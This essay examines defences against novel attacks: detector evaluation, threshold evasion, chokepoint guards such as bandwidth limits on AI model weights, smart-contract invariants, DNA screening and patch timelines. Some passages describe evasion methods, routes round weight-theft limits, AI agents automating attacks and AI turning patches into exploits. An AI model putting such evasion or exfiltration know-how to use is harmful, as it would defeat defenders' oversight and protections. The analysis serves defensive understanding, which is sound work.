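*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses six families of attack from CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded traffic. It withholds each family in turn and retrains every detector on harmless traffic and the other five. Each time, it also resets the alarm threshold on the same harmless sample to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. This makes the detection rates comparable, since any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more traffic.

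The study also tests each detector on familiar attacks disguised by slight changes to their measurements, and compares its worst result on these with its average result on the withheld families. As the title indicates, the worst result on disguised attacks cannot stand in for the average on withheld families. Someone buying a detector for its resistance to disguised attacks would still need to ask how it performs on unfamiliar ones.

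A false-alarm rate of 1% is convenient for research, but at the site Axelsson imagined it would produce 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 20 true ones. A detector could do very well in this test and still be unusable at such a site.

*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) instead sets the threshold so that a detector catches 95% of a given attack class, then measures the false alarms. Ordinary classifiers, trained on labelled attacks, did significantly worse on classes withheld from training. Anomaly detectors did poorly compared with those classifiers even on known classes. CLAD, a model that learns by contrasting examples with one another, did significantly better than either group on the withheld classes.

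This supports Sommer and Paxson's suspicion that training only on normal traffic wastes useful information. But setting the 95% threshold requires examples of the "unknown" attack, and a defender has to choose a threshold before the attack arrives. The measure therefore shows how well a model could separate the attack from normal traffic, not how well it would perform in use.

A dataset's mix of traffic can also make results look better than they are. *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2025) withholds the four rarest attack types in UNSW-NB15, a dataset of about 2.5 million records. Attacks make up 12.6% of these records, compared with 0.002% at Axelsson's site. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attack records and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 93% of its alarms would be real in the full dataset, but only about 0.2% would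 be real at Axelsson's site.

The attacks withheld from training may not be very new either. Worms, one of the four rare types, spread by exploiting software flaws, and the training data still include a large general category of exploits. A detector that flags a worm may therefore be recognising its similarity to exploits it was trained on.

Some high accuracy scores are weak evidence that a model can detect new attacks. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) trains on one dataset and tests on another, and reports 99.07% accuracy on novel attacks with 2.21% false alarms. But it labelled test records as zero-day attacks if their distance from a reference exceeded a threshold. A model can score highly by learning that rule, whether or not the distant records are attacks. Even if the figures were sound, the false-alarm rate would be more than twice the rate in the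 first row of the table above.

The datasets contain mistakes. The 2026 study of withheld families used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 because other researchers had found errors in how the original traffic was grouped and labelled. A detector trained on such data may learn the errors. Withholding a family also doesn't test whether a detector will work on another network, since the harmless traffic, the machines and the measuring tools all stay the same. In the study this was deliberate, to isolate the effect of an unfamiliar attack. A company that installs the detector changes all three at once and should expect a worse result, at least until it retrains the detector on its own traffic.

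*Zero Day Attacks* (2026), a survey, argues that many detectors advertised for zero-day attacks really detect anomalous behaviour, which may have nothing to do with a new vulnerability. The accountant's download, for example, involves no software flaw, while an intruder may exploit a new flaw with a single request that looks ordinary. A withheld class is new only to the detector, and the researchers who recorded it already knew which measurements would show it.

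### Staying within the profile or moving it

As Cohen pointed out, an attacker can stay below a known threshold. The thief with the accountant's password could take 60 files a day, which together with the accountant's usual 40 would just reach the limit of 100. Copying 900 files would then take 15 days instead of one night. The detector would never raise an alarm, but it would slow the thief and give the accountant more chances to notice the theft.

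Some attacks fit the profile of normal behaviour even when the attacker makes no effort to disguise them. Most features that network detectors use describe the size, timing and destination of messages, or how often certain bytes appear in them. A prompt injection may be a customer message of ordinary length, sent at an ordinary time, and these features don't capture its meaning. Denning's assumption that attacks involve abnormal use of a system is therefore least reliable for novel attacks, where defenders need it most, since an attack can violate an assumption that no earlier attack violated without changing anything the profile measures.

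The other way to evade the detector is to change its profile slowly. Many detectors update themselves because people's habits change, and Axelsson warned that an attacker could use this to train the system to treat hostile activity as normal. Suppose the detector calculates a new average each evening, giving 90% of the weight to the old average and 10% to that day's total, and sets the limit 60 files above the new average. If the thief brings each day's total up to the limit, the average and the limit both rise by 6 files a day. After 90 days the thief will have taken about 29,400 files, compared with 5,400 if the profile had never changed.

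Sommer and Paxson considered evasion less urgent than the other problems because it takes effort and expertise, and most attackers in 2010 were looking for any vulnerable site. That view was reasonable then but is less so now that AI agents can alter an attack and retry it automatically, as some did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

A fixed profile would stop the gradual drift, but the accountant's legitimate work also changes. If a new job required 120 files a day, a detector with a fixed limit of 100 would raise an alarm on most working days until somebody changed the limit. A compromise is to let the profile adapt but also compare it with a copy from several months earlier. This would expose the thief's steady increase, but it would also flag employees who had since been promoted, changed departments or taken on a colleague's work.

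## Can a defence guard against the harm instead of the method?

The thief with the accountant's password stayed under the detector's limit by taking fewer files a day, but the files still had to leave the company. A defender who controls what leaves doesn't need to know how the thief got in or whether the downloads look normal for an accountant. A route-agnostic defence like this watches for or blocks a harm without identifying the method that causes it.

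### Routes and chokepoints

A graph can show the possible attacks on a system. Each point is a situation the attacker can reach, such as having a working password, and each arrow is a step from one situation to another. A route is a chain of arrows from the attacker's starting point to the harm.

Suppose an intruder wants a company's design files. There are 10 ways into the network, 10 ways to gain administrator access from there, 10 ways to open the files, and one outbound connection that can carry copies out. That makes 1,000 routes, and a guard on the connection covers all of them. If intruders discover 10 more ways in, there are 2,000 routes, and the guard covers the new ones too, even though nobody has described them.

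The connection is a chokepoint, a place or step that every known route to a given harm must pass through. Some harms need more than one guard. In 1927 the mathematician Karl Menger proved that the smallest number of points needed to block every route equals the largest number of routes that share no points between the start and the harm. If files can also leave the building on a memory stick, there are two such routes, so the company needs at least two guards.

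Menger's theorem applies only to the graph as drawn. An unlisted route adds new arrows, and the guard covers it only if it also passes through the guarded point. The defender therefore needs some reason to think that no route bypasses that point, for example that the building has only one cable. In the model of blocked routes described earlier, a guard at a chokepoint lowers the payoff of every route through it, leaving the attacker with the best route that goes elsewhere.

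### Four conditions

A guard on a chokepoint protects against unlisted attacks only under four conditions:

- **The defender can define the harm and measure it.** "A file outside the public folder opens" is measurable, but "somebody misuses a file" isn't.
- **No route avoids the guarded points.** A guard on the network connection doesn't affect the memory stick.
- **The guard acts in time.** An alarm that goes off after the last file has left may help the police, but it doesn't prevent the theft.
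- **The guard itself resists attack.** An intruder who can switch it off has found a route round it.

The web server's check on file names meets all four if every request to open a file goes through it and outsiders can't change the server's code. Drexler's surveillance of physical capability would have to meet them for the whole world, which is much harder.

### How small leaks add up

Guards also make mistakes. Suppose a guard misses 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A guard that stops 99% of attempts may be good enough against a burglar, who makes only a few, but not against a program that can make hundreds in a night.

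Following up on alarms considerably lowers the attacker's chance of success. If the defenders permanently stop the attacker after one in ten of the attempts they catch, the chance that the attacker ever gets through is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Without follow-up, the guard would have to miss a tenth as many attempts to give similar protection over 100 attempts.

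But attempts are rarely independent. If the guard has a blind spot, a method that gets through once will probably work every time, and the attacker can share it. Similarly, adding a second guard that also misses 1% reduces the combined rate to 1 in 10,000 only if the two guards fail independently.

### Watching what happens to files

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. In 2016, Scaife, Carter and colleagues described a Windows ransomware detector called CryptoDrop in *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*. CryptoDrop monitors the user's documents and measures how they change, without examining the suspect program.

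CryptoDrop relies mainly on three signs. One is a change in a file's type, which software can usually recognise from certain bytes in certain places. Another is that the new version has nothing in common with the old one, according to a standard similarity score. The last is that a program writes data that is more random than the data it reads. The measure of randomness is entropy,

e = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

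where pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. Entropy is 0 if all the bytes are the same and 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. Encrypted data comes very close to 8.

Each sign can have an innocent cause. For example, a new version of a word processor may change the file type of old documents, and compressing a file raises its entropy. CryptoDrop therefore gives each program points for suspicious changes, suspends it when the total reaches a threshold, and asks the user whether to let it continue. A program that shows all three signs gets extra points and is suspended at a lower threshold.

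Scaife and colleagues collected 2,663 suspected ransomware samples, but only 492 attacked the test files. CryptoDrop stopped all 492, which came from 14 families. The median loss was 10 files out of 5,099, and the worst was 33. One family caused larger losses than most because it attacked the smallest documents first, and the similarity score doesn't work on files under 512 bytes. When the researchers reran one sample without those files, the loss fell from 29 files to 7.

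CryptoDrop's advantage over signatures was clearest with a sample written as a short script. Only 8 of 57 antivirus products flagged it, and two of those eight no longer did after the researchers added a single character. CryptoDrop stopped the original script after 11 files.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Of 30 ordinary Windows programs, only the compression tool 7-zip set off an alarm. Short tests of 30 programs can't show how often CryptoDrop would interrupt people over years of normal use, and Axelsson's calculation showed how much that rate matters. But a person who has just started compressing a folder can easily answer CryptoDrop's prompt, whereas an analyst who receives an alarm about an accountant's downloads has to investigate.

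CryptoDrop meets the other conditions less well. It can act only after some damage, and one of the ten lost files might be the only copy of something important. It runs deep inside Windows, where ordinary malicious programs can't alter it, but ransomware gangs have since routinely disabled security software before encrypting anything.

### From encrypting data to stealing it

Scaife and colleagues deliberately left out ransomware that steals information. They considered it a nuisance that victims could deal with by wiping the computer or recovering their data from the disk. That was reasonable in 2016, when the main threat was losing access to one's own files.

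From late 2019, a gang called Maze copied victims' files before encrypting them and threatened to publish the copies. Other gangs soon did the same, and some stopped encrypting altogether. In 2023, the Cl0p gang used a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from organisations that used it. The gang then demanded money without encrypting anything.

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a theft like this shows none of CryptoDrop's three signs. Backups, the usual remedy for encryption, don't help either. The criminals always wanted money, and encryption was only one way to pressure a victim. When defenders got better at preventing or undoing that harm, criminals could turn to a different one that served the same aim. This is the nearest unblocked strategy again, except that defenders had blocked a harm instead of a method, so a defender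 who has covered every route to one harm can still be exposed to another.

### Limiting how much data can leave

However, a thief has to move stolen copies out of the defender's systems, which gives the defender another chance to stop the theft. Anthropic uses this approach to protect its models' weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how a model behaves. Someone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic announced the measure on 22 May 2025 as part of a stricter set of protections called ASL-3.

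Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a limit on the rate at which data can leave the secure network. Because a large model's weights take up a lot of space, the limit makes them slow to steal. An unusually large flow also gives security staff something to detect and block. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems could hardly finish before somebody noticed.

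A simple calculation shows how much the limit matters. The table assumes 2 terabytes of weights, and its limits are illustrative, not Anthropic's own.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

If outgoing data were limited to 10 megabits per second, defenders would have more than two weeks to notice the theft. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need under five days. The company can't choose the lowest limit, because it also has to send answers to customers and move new models between data centres.

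In its full report on ASL-3, Anthropic calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls, and says it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. It also says that setting the limits had a side benefit, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why.

The hardest condition to meet is that no route avoids the guard. Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, points out that the company has promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at its cloud providers. If a provider's staff could copy the weights from machines they run, a limit on traffic leaving Anthropic's network would not stop them.

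Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state programmes that target the company with novel attack chains, and roughly ten non-state groups that could develop such attacks. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that defending against these attackers would require more security investment than it has made so far. The standard also excludes sophisticated insiders, some of whom might be able to change bandwidth limits. Even so, a bandwidth limit should be among the more useful measures against a novel break-in, because it works the same way however the intruder got in.

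It protects only things that are large. A password, or a valuable idea about how to train a model, fits in a short email.

### Invariants in smart contracts

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every permitted state of a system, and a smart contract can check one during each transaction. If the check fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction before the theft takes effect. Few other systems have this advantage in timing. The check only has to catch a violation when it happens, whereas a proof establishes in advance that the invariant will always hold.

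In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well such checks would have worked against 27 real Ethereum exploits that together cost more than $2 billion. They collected 23 general kinds of invariant from auditors, researchers and developers. For each of 42 victim contracts, their tool, Trace2Inv, used the first 70% of the transactions before the attack to set the exact limits. They then tested the resulting checks on the remaining 30% and on the attack itself.

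| Guard | Exploits blocked, out of 27 | Harmless transactions blocked | Blocked exploits that an informed attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computing fee supplied with a call | 18 | 2.4% | 17 |
| Cap on the tokens that can leave at once | 17 | 0.4% | 5 |
| Ban on calls from other contracts | 15 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Combination that blocks most exploits | 23 | 3.99% | 3 |
| Best combination with under 1% false alarms | 20 | 0.28% | 2 |

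The last column counts exploits that could still have earned about as much if the attacker had known about the guard and adapted. No single guard blocked more exploits than the cap on computing fees, but nearly all the attackers could have avoided it by supplying less, because the thefts didn't require such high fees. The ban on calls from other contracts, by contrast, removed something those attacks needed, since a flash loan requires a contract to carry out all the steps in one transaction.

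The checks are cheap to run. In the four contracts that Chen and colleagues measured, the combination that blocked most exploits added at most 0.07% to users' computing fees. The other combination added up to 4.09%, or an estimated 0.68% with a newer Ethereum feature. A greater drawback is that banning calls from other contracts prevents honest services from building on one another, which is much of the appeal of decentralised finance.

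These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose the best combinations by their performance on the same 27 exploits. But the method also flagged two thefts that nobody had reported when the researchers collected their cases, and which were first counted as false alarms.

Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, report an even better result, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks. They wrote an invariant for each of 28 past exploits, and all 28 blocked the attack. They already knew exactly how each attack had worked, though, and they couldn't write a suitable invariant for another 25 exploits in the time they had. Several of the 28 invariants are repairs to a particular hole, such as a missing check that the caller owns the account. Three automated tools for finding invariants produced only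 2 of the 28 between them.

Bobadilla and colleagues also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions and found that 98.3% behaved as before. But two busy contracts account for 93% of those transactions, and only about 80% of the rest were unchanged. Some of the blocked transactions were earlier attacks or misuse, but nearly 1,000 were legitimate. In one case, the new rule stopped 88 of 93 transactions because it didn't allow for a program that ran routine tasks. A developer who adds an invariant therefore has to understand both legitimate use and potential attacks.

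### Circuit breakers

A cap on withdrawals is perhaps the simplest invariant. People often call it a circuit breaker, although Chen and colleagues use that name for all their guards. A cap on each transaction isn't enough by itself, because users and some thieves can split a large withdrawal into smaller ones. A cap on the total that can leave in a given period is harder to get around.

Suppose a lending service lets no more than 2% of its remaining funds leave in any hour, and its staff need six hours to notice a theft and halt withdrawals. A thief can take at most about 11% of the funds (1 − 0.98⁶). Without the cap, the thief could take everything in a single transaction. The cap limits losses from any method of attack, including the theft of keys, which caused most of the losses in the first half of 2026. But it fails if a stolen key also lets the thief raise the cap.

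The cap applies to honest customers too. If a rumour makes customers who hold half the funds want their money at once, paying them all will take about 34 hours, and knowing they may have to wait could make them withdraw sooner. Someone could also keep using up the hourly allowance just to stop others from withdrawing, a different harm from the one the cap was meant to prevent.

### Screening orders for DNA

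Biology has a choke point similar to the outbound connection. Researchers can design a protein on a computer, but to make it they usually need physical DNA that encodes it, and many order this DNA from specialist companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis as a key choke point because it turns digital designs into physical instructions. Many companies screen orders by comparing them with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins.

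This defence sits at a chokepoint and covers every customer and purpose. But it isn't fully independent of the route an attacker takes, because it recognises danger from a list, much like signature detection. A harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list may pass.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). heise online's *Study* reports that they used openly available AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, which missed thousands. The researchers then worked with the suppliers on updates, after which the systems flagged on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so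 they couldn't establish how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous.

Eric Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* concludes that updated software can flag proteins of concern even after AI has altered their sequences. The update extended the defence to more variants of listed threats. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that predicting harmful proteins that don't derive from any known one remains a harder problem. Such proteins can't be added to a list until somebody recognises that they are dangerous.

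The remaining 3% matters less than it might seem from the calculation about leaks, because a company that receives a suspicious order has the customer's name and address and can refuse further orders. An attacker therefore can't try hundreds of times without risk. This protection is weaker if companies don't tell one another about refused orders.

Laboratories can also increasingly bypass the companies by making DNA on their own synthesis machines instead of ordering it. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes James Diggans, one of the study's authors, who says a 2023 American executive order encourages the makers of such machines to screen their customers, and describes the aim as several layers of control. But President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, and in May 2025 he instructed officials to revise the federal rules on screening. Checking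 a machine's buyer once is also a weaker guard than checking each order, because the buyer can later sell the machine or let someone else use it.

### Looking for growth in sewage

A defence can look for the growth of an outbreak instead of relying on a list of dangerous organisms. In many kinds of infection, people shed the pathogen's genetic material into the sewers. A laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in wastewater samples taken every few days and look for any sequence whose share keeps multiplying. The sequence doesn't have to match anything in a database, so the method could in principle detect an unknown natural virus or a designed one.

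This is difficult because most of the material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. In 2023, researchers at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project that develops this kind of monitoring, estimated what share of sequenced fragments would come from the virus that causes COVID-19 if 1% of a population caught it in a week. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 2.6 billion, depending on which of four earlier studies they used. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of that range.

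These estimates lead to very different costs. Suppose a laboratory wants to notice the virus when 1 in 10,000 people catch it in a week, which makes its share of the sample a hundred times smaller than in the estimates. Suppose also that the laboratory needs 100 fragments of the virus to be confident, and that sequencing costs $1,000 per billion fragments. In the best case, it must sequence about 42 billion fragments a week, at a cost of $42,000 a week or around $2.2 million a year. In the worst case, sequencing costs about $26 million a week. The cost therefore depends largely on how well the laboratory can separate viruses from the rest of the sample.

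One way to save money is to pick out fragments that resemble a chosen set of viruses before sequencing. The Observatory's researchers estimated that this could reduce the yearly cost of detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 by a factor of 24 to 29. But the saving comes partly from relying on a list again, so the method helps only with viruses on the list and their relatives, and may make unexpected ones harder to find.

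A sequence can also become more common in sewage without being dangerous. Viruses from vegetables appear when the vegetables are in season, and bacteria multiply in the pipes. Analysts have to work out whether a growing sequence comes from something that is infecting people. Sommer and Paxson described the same problem in computer networks and called it the semantic gap.

Monitoring has to be quick because the epidemic keeps growing. If infections double every week, it takes six or seven weeks to go from 1 new case per 10,000 people a week to 1 per 100. At that rate, if collecting, sequencing and checking samples takes two weeks, the number of new cases a week quadruples in the meantime. Even a prompt alarm doesn't stop the epidemic by itself, because someone still has to decide how to respond.

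### Cleaning the air

Air cleaning avoids the problem of detection altogether. Filters, fresh air and certain kinds of ultraviolet light remove or disable airborne germs of many kinds. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of infectious particles eventually settles at

C = E / (V × r)

where E is the rate at which infected people release particles, V is the volume of the room and r is the rate at which particles are removed. If fresh air replaces the room's contents twice an hour, and filters add the equivalent of six more replacements, r rises from 2 to 8 and the concentration falls to a quarter.

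This could be enough to stop an outbreak, depending on how the disease spreads. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, 1.6 of them through shared indoor air, and that the risk is proportional to the concentration. Cleaning every indoor space to this standard would reduce the 1.6 to 0.4. Each person would then infect 0.8 others, and the outbreak would shrink. If only one of the two infections came through shared air, the total would fall to 1.25, and the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly.

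Air filters work from the first day of an outbreak and produce no false alarms, because nobody has to identify the germ or respond to an alarm. But building owners have to pay for them all the time, including the years when nothing dangerous is circulating. Filters do little to stop infection by touch, food or water, or between people talking face to face, and filters in offices don't protect anyone in a home without them.

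### Lists of harms and boundaries

A defender who guards against harms still needs a list of them, but it is shorter than a list of attack methods and changes more slowly. MITRE's catalogue, for example, has far fewer tactics than techniques. A company could probably list the outcomes it fears most on one page, but nobody could list every way to cause them.

The list of harms is shorter than the list of methods, but an omission from it can be more serious. A guard against a harm may still stop a method the defender has never heard of, but there may be no guard against a harm the defender left out, as CryptoDrop's designers left out theft.

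The defender must also decide where the protected system begins and ends. A limit on outbound data needs a definition of "outside", a withdrawal cap needs a list of the accounts it covers, and screening of DNA orders needs a definition of who counts as a supplier. These boundaries can change without an attacker doing anything. When a company starts to run its model on someone else's machines, or a laboratory buys its own synthesiser, this may open a route that the existing defence doesn't check. The people who make such decisions often aren't responsible for the defence, and may not realise they have changed what it covers.

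## Can a defence be respecified fast enough after a new attack appears?

A defender who fails to foresee an attack can still respecify the defence, which means changing its specification after somebody has found the attack, for example by adding the threat, a sensor that can detect it or a response that stops it. Antivirus companies have done this for decades, and Finkel's advice that armies should prepare to recover from surprise relies on the same ability. How well respecification works depends on how much damage the attack does before the new version is running.

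### Services that design their successors

A defence made of fixed services can still change, because one service can stay exactly as its developers tested it while another designs its replacement. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that a comprehensive set of AI services would include "the service of developing new services". His report lists monitoring deployed systems, assessing users' feedback, and upgrading and testing among the tasks that AI could perform. If a virus scanner misses a new worm, a monitoring service reports the infection, a development service produces a better scanner, and the owners install it, so the original scanner doesn't need to diagnose the failure. Because developers can collect reports from every copy in use, one customer's infection can lead to protection for all the others.

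This seems a good answer to the complaint that bounded systems can't adapt, although a service that redesigns defences may need wider knowledge and powers than the defences themselves.

Developers may also have had some practice before a serious new attack appears. Drexler argues that large failures rarely come before smaller ones; small aircraft, for example, crashed before large ones did. But he was writing about what AI developers learn from their own systems. An attacker who discovers a new method can save it for a valuable target, so the first failure defenders see may be a large one.

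Even when small failures come first, defenders don't always act on them. Balancer's older pools still had their rounding flaw in 2025, although thieves had already exploited rounding errors in two other services. Drexler also cautions that if computers are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI when the right software arrives, change could be faster than ever before. That would leave less time to learn from small surprises.

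### Five stages of the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the first successful attack until the new defence is in place. During that time, defenders have to notice that something is wrong, diagnose how the attack works, build a remedy, test it and deploy it.

Suppose an attack compromises 50 systems an hour until the remedy is running everywhere.

| Stage | Slow cycle | Slow cycle with diagnosis and building ten times faster | Fast cycle |
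|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 24 hours | 24 hours | 30 minutes |
| Diagnosing | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Building | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Testing | 12 hours | 12 hours | 30 minutes |
| Deploying | 16 hours | 16 hours | 40 minutes |
| Total | 72 hours | 54 hours | 2 hours |
| Systems compromised | 3,600 | 2,700 | 100 |

A development service that made diagnosis and building ten times faster would prevent only a quarter of the damage. To cut the damage from 3,600 systems to 100, defenders have to shorten every stage.

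The difference is much larger if the attack spreads by itself. If it starts with 50 systems and the number doubles every six hours, it reaches 63 systems in two hours and about 205,000 in 72, unless it runs out of vulnerable systems first. A faster response doesn't help where the first success is final, as when a thief empties a smart contract in a single transaction.

### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

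Noticing a new attack can take far longer than all the other stages combined. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) summarise their 2012 study of records from 11 million computers. They took files that antivirus software had eventually recognised as exploits and looked up when each had first appeared on a computer. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. Shortening the rest of the cycle from 72 hours to 2 would have reduced the average period of exposure by less than 1%.

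However, most of these attacks were small while they were secret. Fifteen of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. The rate of compromise therefore varies greatly over the window, and a quick repair after disclosure can prevent much more harm than the small share of the window it removes would suggest.

Bilge and Dumitras also found that exploits for 42% of the vulnerabilities they tracked appeared within 30 days of disclosure. More recent figures are much lower. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's figure for the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means exploitation began before a patch was available. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026*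 that this now happens routinely.

A few flaws exploited long before their patches can make the average negative even if most are exploited afterwards. If attackers exploit ten flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 100 days before it, the average is about −6 days. A median is less sensitive to such outliers. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. It confirmed attacks on 146 serious new flaws in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but, by its count, only about 0.8% of those disclosed. Defenders who can tell which flaws attackers will choose therefore have far fewer urgent repairs to make.

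The website Zero Day Clock puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, and predicts one minute in 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) quotes the site's data but warns that they may be less relevant than they appear. The one-minute prediction deserves particular caution, although Infosecurity Magazine also reports that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a set of AI-discovered flaws in PHP, began 19 minutes after disclosure. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates an earlier attempt to 17 October, four days before the patch.

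### How quickly defenders repair them

Patching takes weeks or months. A Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. The organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list, down from 38% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) gives a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws, based on February 2026 data.

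By contrast, Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports figures from the testing company Synack, whose customers cut their average repair time from 63 days to 38 in 2025. Organisations that pay a company to look for flaws probably repair them faster than most. The three studies measure different things, so they can't show whether repair is getting faster in general, but they all report times far longer than many attackers need.

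With a median repair time of 43 days and a steady rate of repair, organisations would have fixed only about 8% of cases by the fifth day. They probably repair their most exposed systems first, so the remaining 92% would somewhat overstate the danger.

### React2Shell in December 2025

React is a popular toolkit for building websites, and part of it can run on the site's server. React2Shell was a flaw that let an outsider run code on such a server without logging in. React (2025) records that the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on 29 November. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the developers had a fix and had begun working with hosting companies. They released the patch and disclosed the flaw on 3 December.

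Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) reports that within hours attackers were scanning for vulnerable sites and trying to break in. Amazon's decoy servers also recorded attempts from infrastructure linked to Chinese state groups, according to Security Affairs' *AWS*. A working exploit began to circulate publicly after about 30 hours, and Davidson (2025) says in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he shared his own several hours later. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a case in which several groups attacked the same victim within a short time and the victim's website was defaced.

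Because a friendly researcher found the flaw, the developers could diagnose it and build a fix before most attackers knew about it. The owners of individual websites then had to deploy the fix themselves, and some had just a few hours to do it.

A second round of patches followed on 11 December, after researchers trying to break the first ones found two more flaws, which could stop a server from answering or expose its source code. The React team told users who had already updated to update again, although the original fix still prevented outsiders from running code.

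React2Shell was a new flaw of a familiar kind, which helps explain why the developers could fix it in about two days. A new class of attack may take much longer because nobody knows what a good remedy would be. Prompt injection, for example, still has no general fix, and neither do timing channels on some processors. Published repair times are of little use for such cases because they mostly measure how long owners take to install an existing patch.

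### The CrowdStrike failure

Going faster also increases the risk that the remedy will do harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. The company sends out new detection rules separately from new versions of the software so that it can react quickly to new attack techniques. The update that day contained rules meant to detect a recently observed misuse of a Windows feature that programs use to exchange messages.

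CrowdStrike published a root cause analysis that August. The format for these rules had 21 input fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch had done no harm. One of the new rules needed the missing value, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read it from the wrong part of memory. The company's checking tool had approved the rule because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many computers by hand.

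The company then added checks on the number of inputs and tested a wider range of rules. It also began releasing rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and gave customers more control over when to receive them.

A staged release takes longer, but often not much longer. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In that hour, the attack in the earlier example would have compromised another 50 systems. If a crash and a compromise do equal harm, the wait is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 1 in 170,000. For an attack that compromises 50,000 systems an hour, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 170.

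Defenders under time pressure can make similar mistakes. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, caused an outage while trying to protect its customers from the React2Shell vulnerability.

### What AI speeds up for each side

Software can detect some attacks within minutes, but people may still take hours to respond. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin the response and another nine hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total time, so even instant detection would have saved almost no time.

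Kutscher reports that in the espionage and North Korean IT worker cases that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders typically went undetected for 122 days. One kind of malware stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days. Organisations that keep activity logs for only 90 days would by then have lost the records they needed to diagnose the intrusion.

AI helps both attackers and defenders diagnose flaws, and a patch can give attackers a head start by showing them what the developers changed. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes a test on Drupal, a system for managing websites. Using Claude Code, with one human intervention, researchers turned a newly published patch into a working exploit in 51 minutes. They estimated that an expert without AI would need at least a couple of days. Defenders can use the same method to reproduce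 an attack and check whether their fix stops it.

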